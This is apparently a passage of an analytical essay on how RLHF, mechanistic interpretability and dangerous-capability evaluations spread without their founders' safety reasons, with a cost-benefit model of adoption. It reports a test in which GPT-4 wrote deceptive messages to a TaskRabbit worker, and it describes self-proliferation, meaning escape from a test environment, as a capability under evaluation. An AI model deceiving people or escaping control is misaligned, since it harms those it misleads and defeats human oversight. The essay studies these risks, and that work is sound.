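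The team still wants to help advanced AI go well, and writes that it doesn't much care whether its work counts as mechanistic interpretability. It dropped much of its method but kept its reasons, whereas many companies adopted RLHF without the safety concerns that motivated it. Other safety researchers had doubted the team's method all along. One commenter on the post had deliberately left interpretability out of a 2021 list of unsolved safety problems, and thought the outcome had been entirely foreseeable.

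Investors have been more optimistic. According to SiliconANGLE's *Goodfire raises $150M in funding to enhance its AI interpretability platform* (2026), Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, raised $150 million in February 2026 at a valuation of $1.25 billion from investors including Salesforce and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. In its announcement, *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*, Goodfire says it has halved a language model's rate of false statements and found a new class of biological markers for Alzheimer's disease by examining a model trained on biological data. Goodfire also discusses alignment, which it describes as the ability to specify precisely how AI behaves, but a hospital could buy such a service for the markers without being concerned about alignment.

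### Evaluations for dangerous capabilities

Dangerous-capability evaluations are defined by the concern that motivates them. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) proposes testing whether a model is able to cause extreme harm and whether it is inclined to. Its examples of extreme harm are tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and people losing power to AI systems on a large scale. Its list of dangerous capabilities includes cyberattacks, deception, acquiring weapons and "self-proliferation", or escaping from a test environment and obtaining the money and computers to keep running.

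"Model evaluation for extreme risks" (2023) has 21 authors, including staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, as well as Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano. It treats a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough for extreme harm were it misused or misaligned. Such a model would need strong controls against misuse and strong evidence that it will behave as intended. The paper recommends testing weaker models before a large training run, repeating the tests during the run, and delaying or pausing the run if the results are bad enough.

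A team at the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded after leaving OpenAI, had already tested GPT-4 and Claude for self-proliferation before their wider release. In one test, the researchers used GPT-4 to write deceptive messages to a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs. Google DeepMind was also testing for manipulation, using a game in which a model must get an unsuspecting person to say a particular word.

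Companies soon wrote such tests into their policies, along with the reasons for them. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 ties its tests to catastrophes caused by people misusing a model or by a model acting against its designers' intentions. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of December 2023 explicitly covers existential risk. The British government founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to test advanced models, and listed loss of human control among the subjects the institute would study. A new employee who reads any of these documents will find claim 3, which was absent from the announcement of ChatGPT.

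But Meta is again a more informative case than OpenAI or Anthropic, where many people already shared the worry. Its Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 covers mainly cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and has no separate category for loss of control. Meta thus accepted in writing that AI could contribute to a catastrophe, but it planned for catastrophes started by people who intend harm, which a company can do without accepting claim 2.

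The British institute's emphasis changed in a similar way in February 2025, when the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and stressed crime and national security, although its staff continued to study loss of control. Security ministers have good reason to want to know whether a chatbot can help someone make a nerve agent, even if they have never heard of RLHF.

### Whether the name protects the purpose

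The term "dangerous-capability evaluation" refers to the concern behind the technique, whereas "reinforcement learning from human feedback" describes only a procedure. That wording might make the evaluations harder to separate from their purpose. But the meaning of "alignment" broadened even though that term also named a purpose.

A better explanation is that the tests have few other uses. RLHF produces a model that customers prefer, whereas a test for self-proliferation produces only a result, which isn't worth paying for unless someone might act on it. When a test does have another use, people can more easily run it for reasons other than safety. A company selling security software, for example, could use a test of hacking ability to measure the quality of its product. Shevlane and colleagues warn that developers could train models on published tests, and that results shared between companies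 could alert competitors to coming product improvements. They also want regulators to require the tests, which would give compliance officers a reason to run them whatever they believe about AI risk.

### A hypothesis from three cases

| Technique | Who promoted it, and why | Who adopted it | Ordinary use | What travelled with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | Safety researchers who scaled up earlier practical work, as a step towards supervising systems people can't judge | Nearly every developer of chatbots | Very high | Claim 1; seldom the rest |
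| Mechanistic interpretability | Olah's group and then a safety-minded community, to understand and control models | Academics, AI companies, some start-ups | Low until recently | Often claim 2; claims 3 and 4 unevenly |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | Safety and governance researchers, to detect extreme risks | Leading AI companies, government institutes | Low, apart from security | Claim 3, often through misuse; claim 2 less often |

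The table suggests a hypothesis: the more useful a technique is for ordinary purposes, the less its adopters need its original reasons. Suppose a technique costs c and has an ordinary value of u. It is also worth s to an adopter if claims 2 to 4 are true, and she gives them a probability of p. She should adopt it if

u + p × s > c

which is the same as p > (c − u) / s. With invented values of 10 for c and 40 for s, a technique with an ordinary value of 30 is worth adopting even if p is zero. If the ordinary value is 6, she has to believe the claims with a probability of more than 10%, and if it is 2, more than 20%.

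On this reasoning, people who adopt a less useful technique will believe the claims more strongly on average, even if the technique has never changed anyone's mind, because people who doubt the claims don't adopt it. The founders' reasons therefore appearing more often in documents about evaluations than in documents about RLHF is no evidence that evaluations are more persuasive. Someone with an unpopular worry also faces a trade-off. A very useful technique will reach people who don't share the worry but give them no need to consider it, while a technique with little other use will mostly reach people who are already concerned.

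RLHF fits the hypothesis well. So do correlation and regression, which statisticians kept using without Galton's eugenics. Evaluations fit fairly well, and Meta's framework supports the hypothesis in more detail, because Meta adopted the parts that are useful to someone who rejects claim 2.

Mechanistic interpretability fits the hypothesis worst, because NLP researchers took up the label when the work had little practical use, and many did so without sharing the newcomers' reasons. Grants and eager students are useful to a professor, so there is some justification for saving the hypothesis by counting them as ordinary uses. But if anything that attracts adopters counts as a use, no case could contradict the hypothesis. Goodfire offers a fairer test. If the hypothesis is right and interpretability becomes profitable, papers and products based on it should mention claims 2 to 4 less often than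 they do now.

Three cases are too few to establish a rule, and these three are not independent. Christiano helped to develop both RLHF and the early evaluations, and OpenAI and Anthropic were important in the history of all three techniques. All three also attracted many users, so the comparison leaves out methods whose users may have needed the founders' reasons most, such as debate and recursive reward modelling. The founders of RLHF hoped these methods would follow it, but they have spread far less widely.
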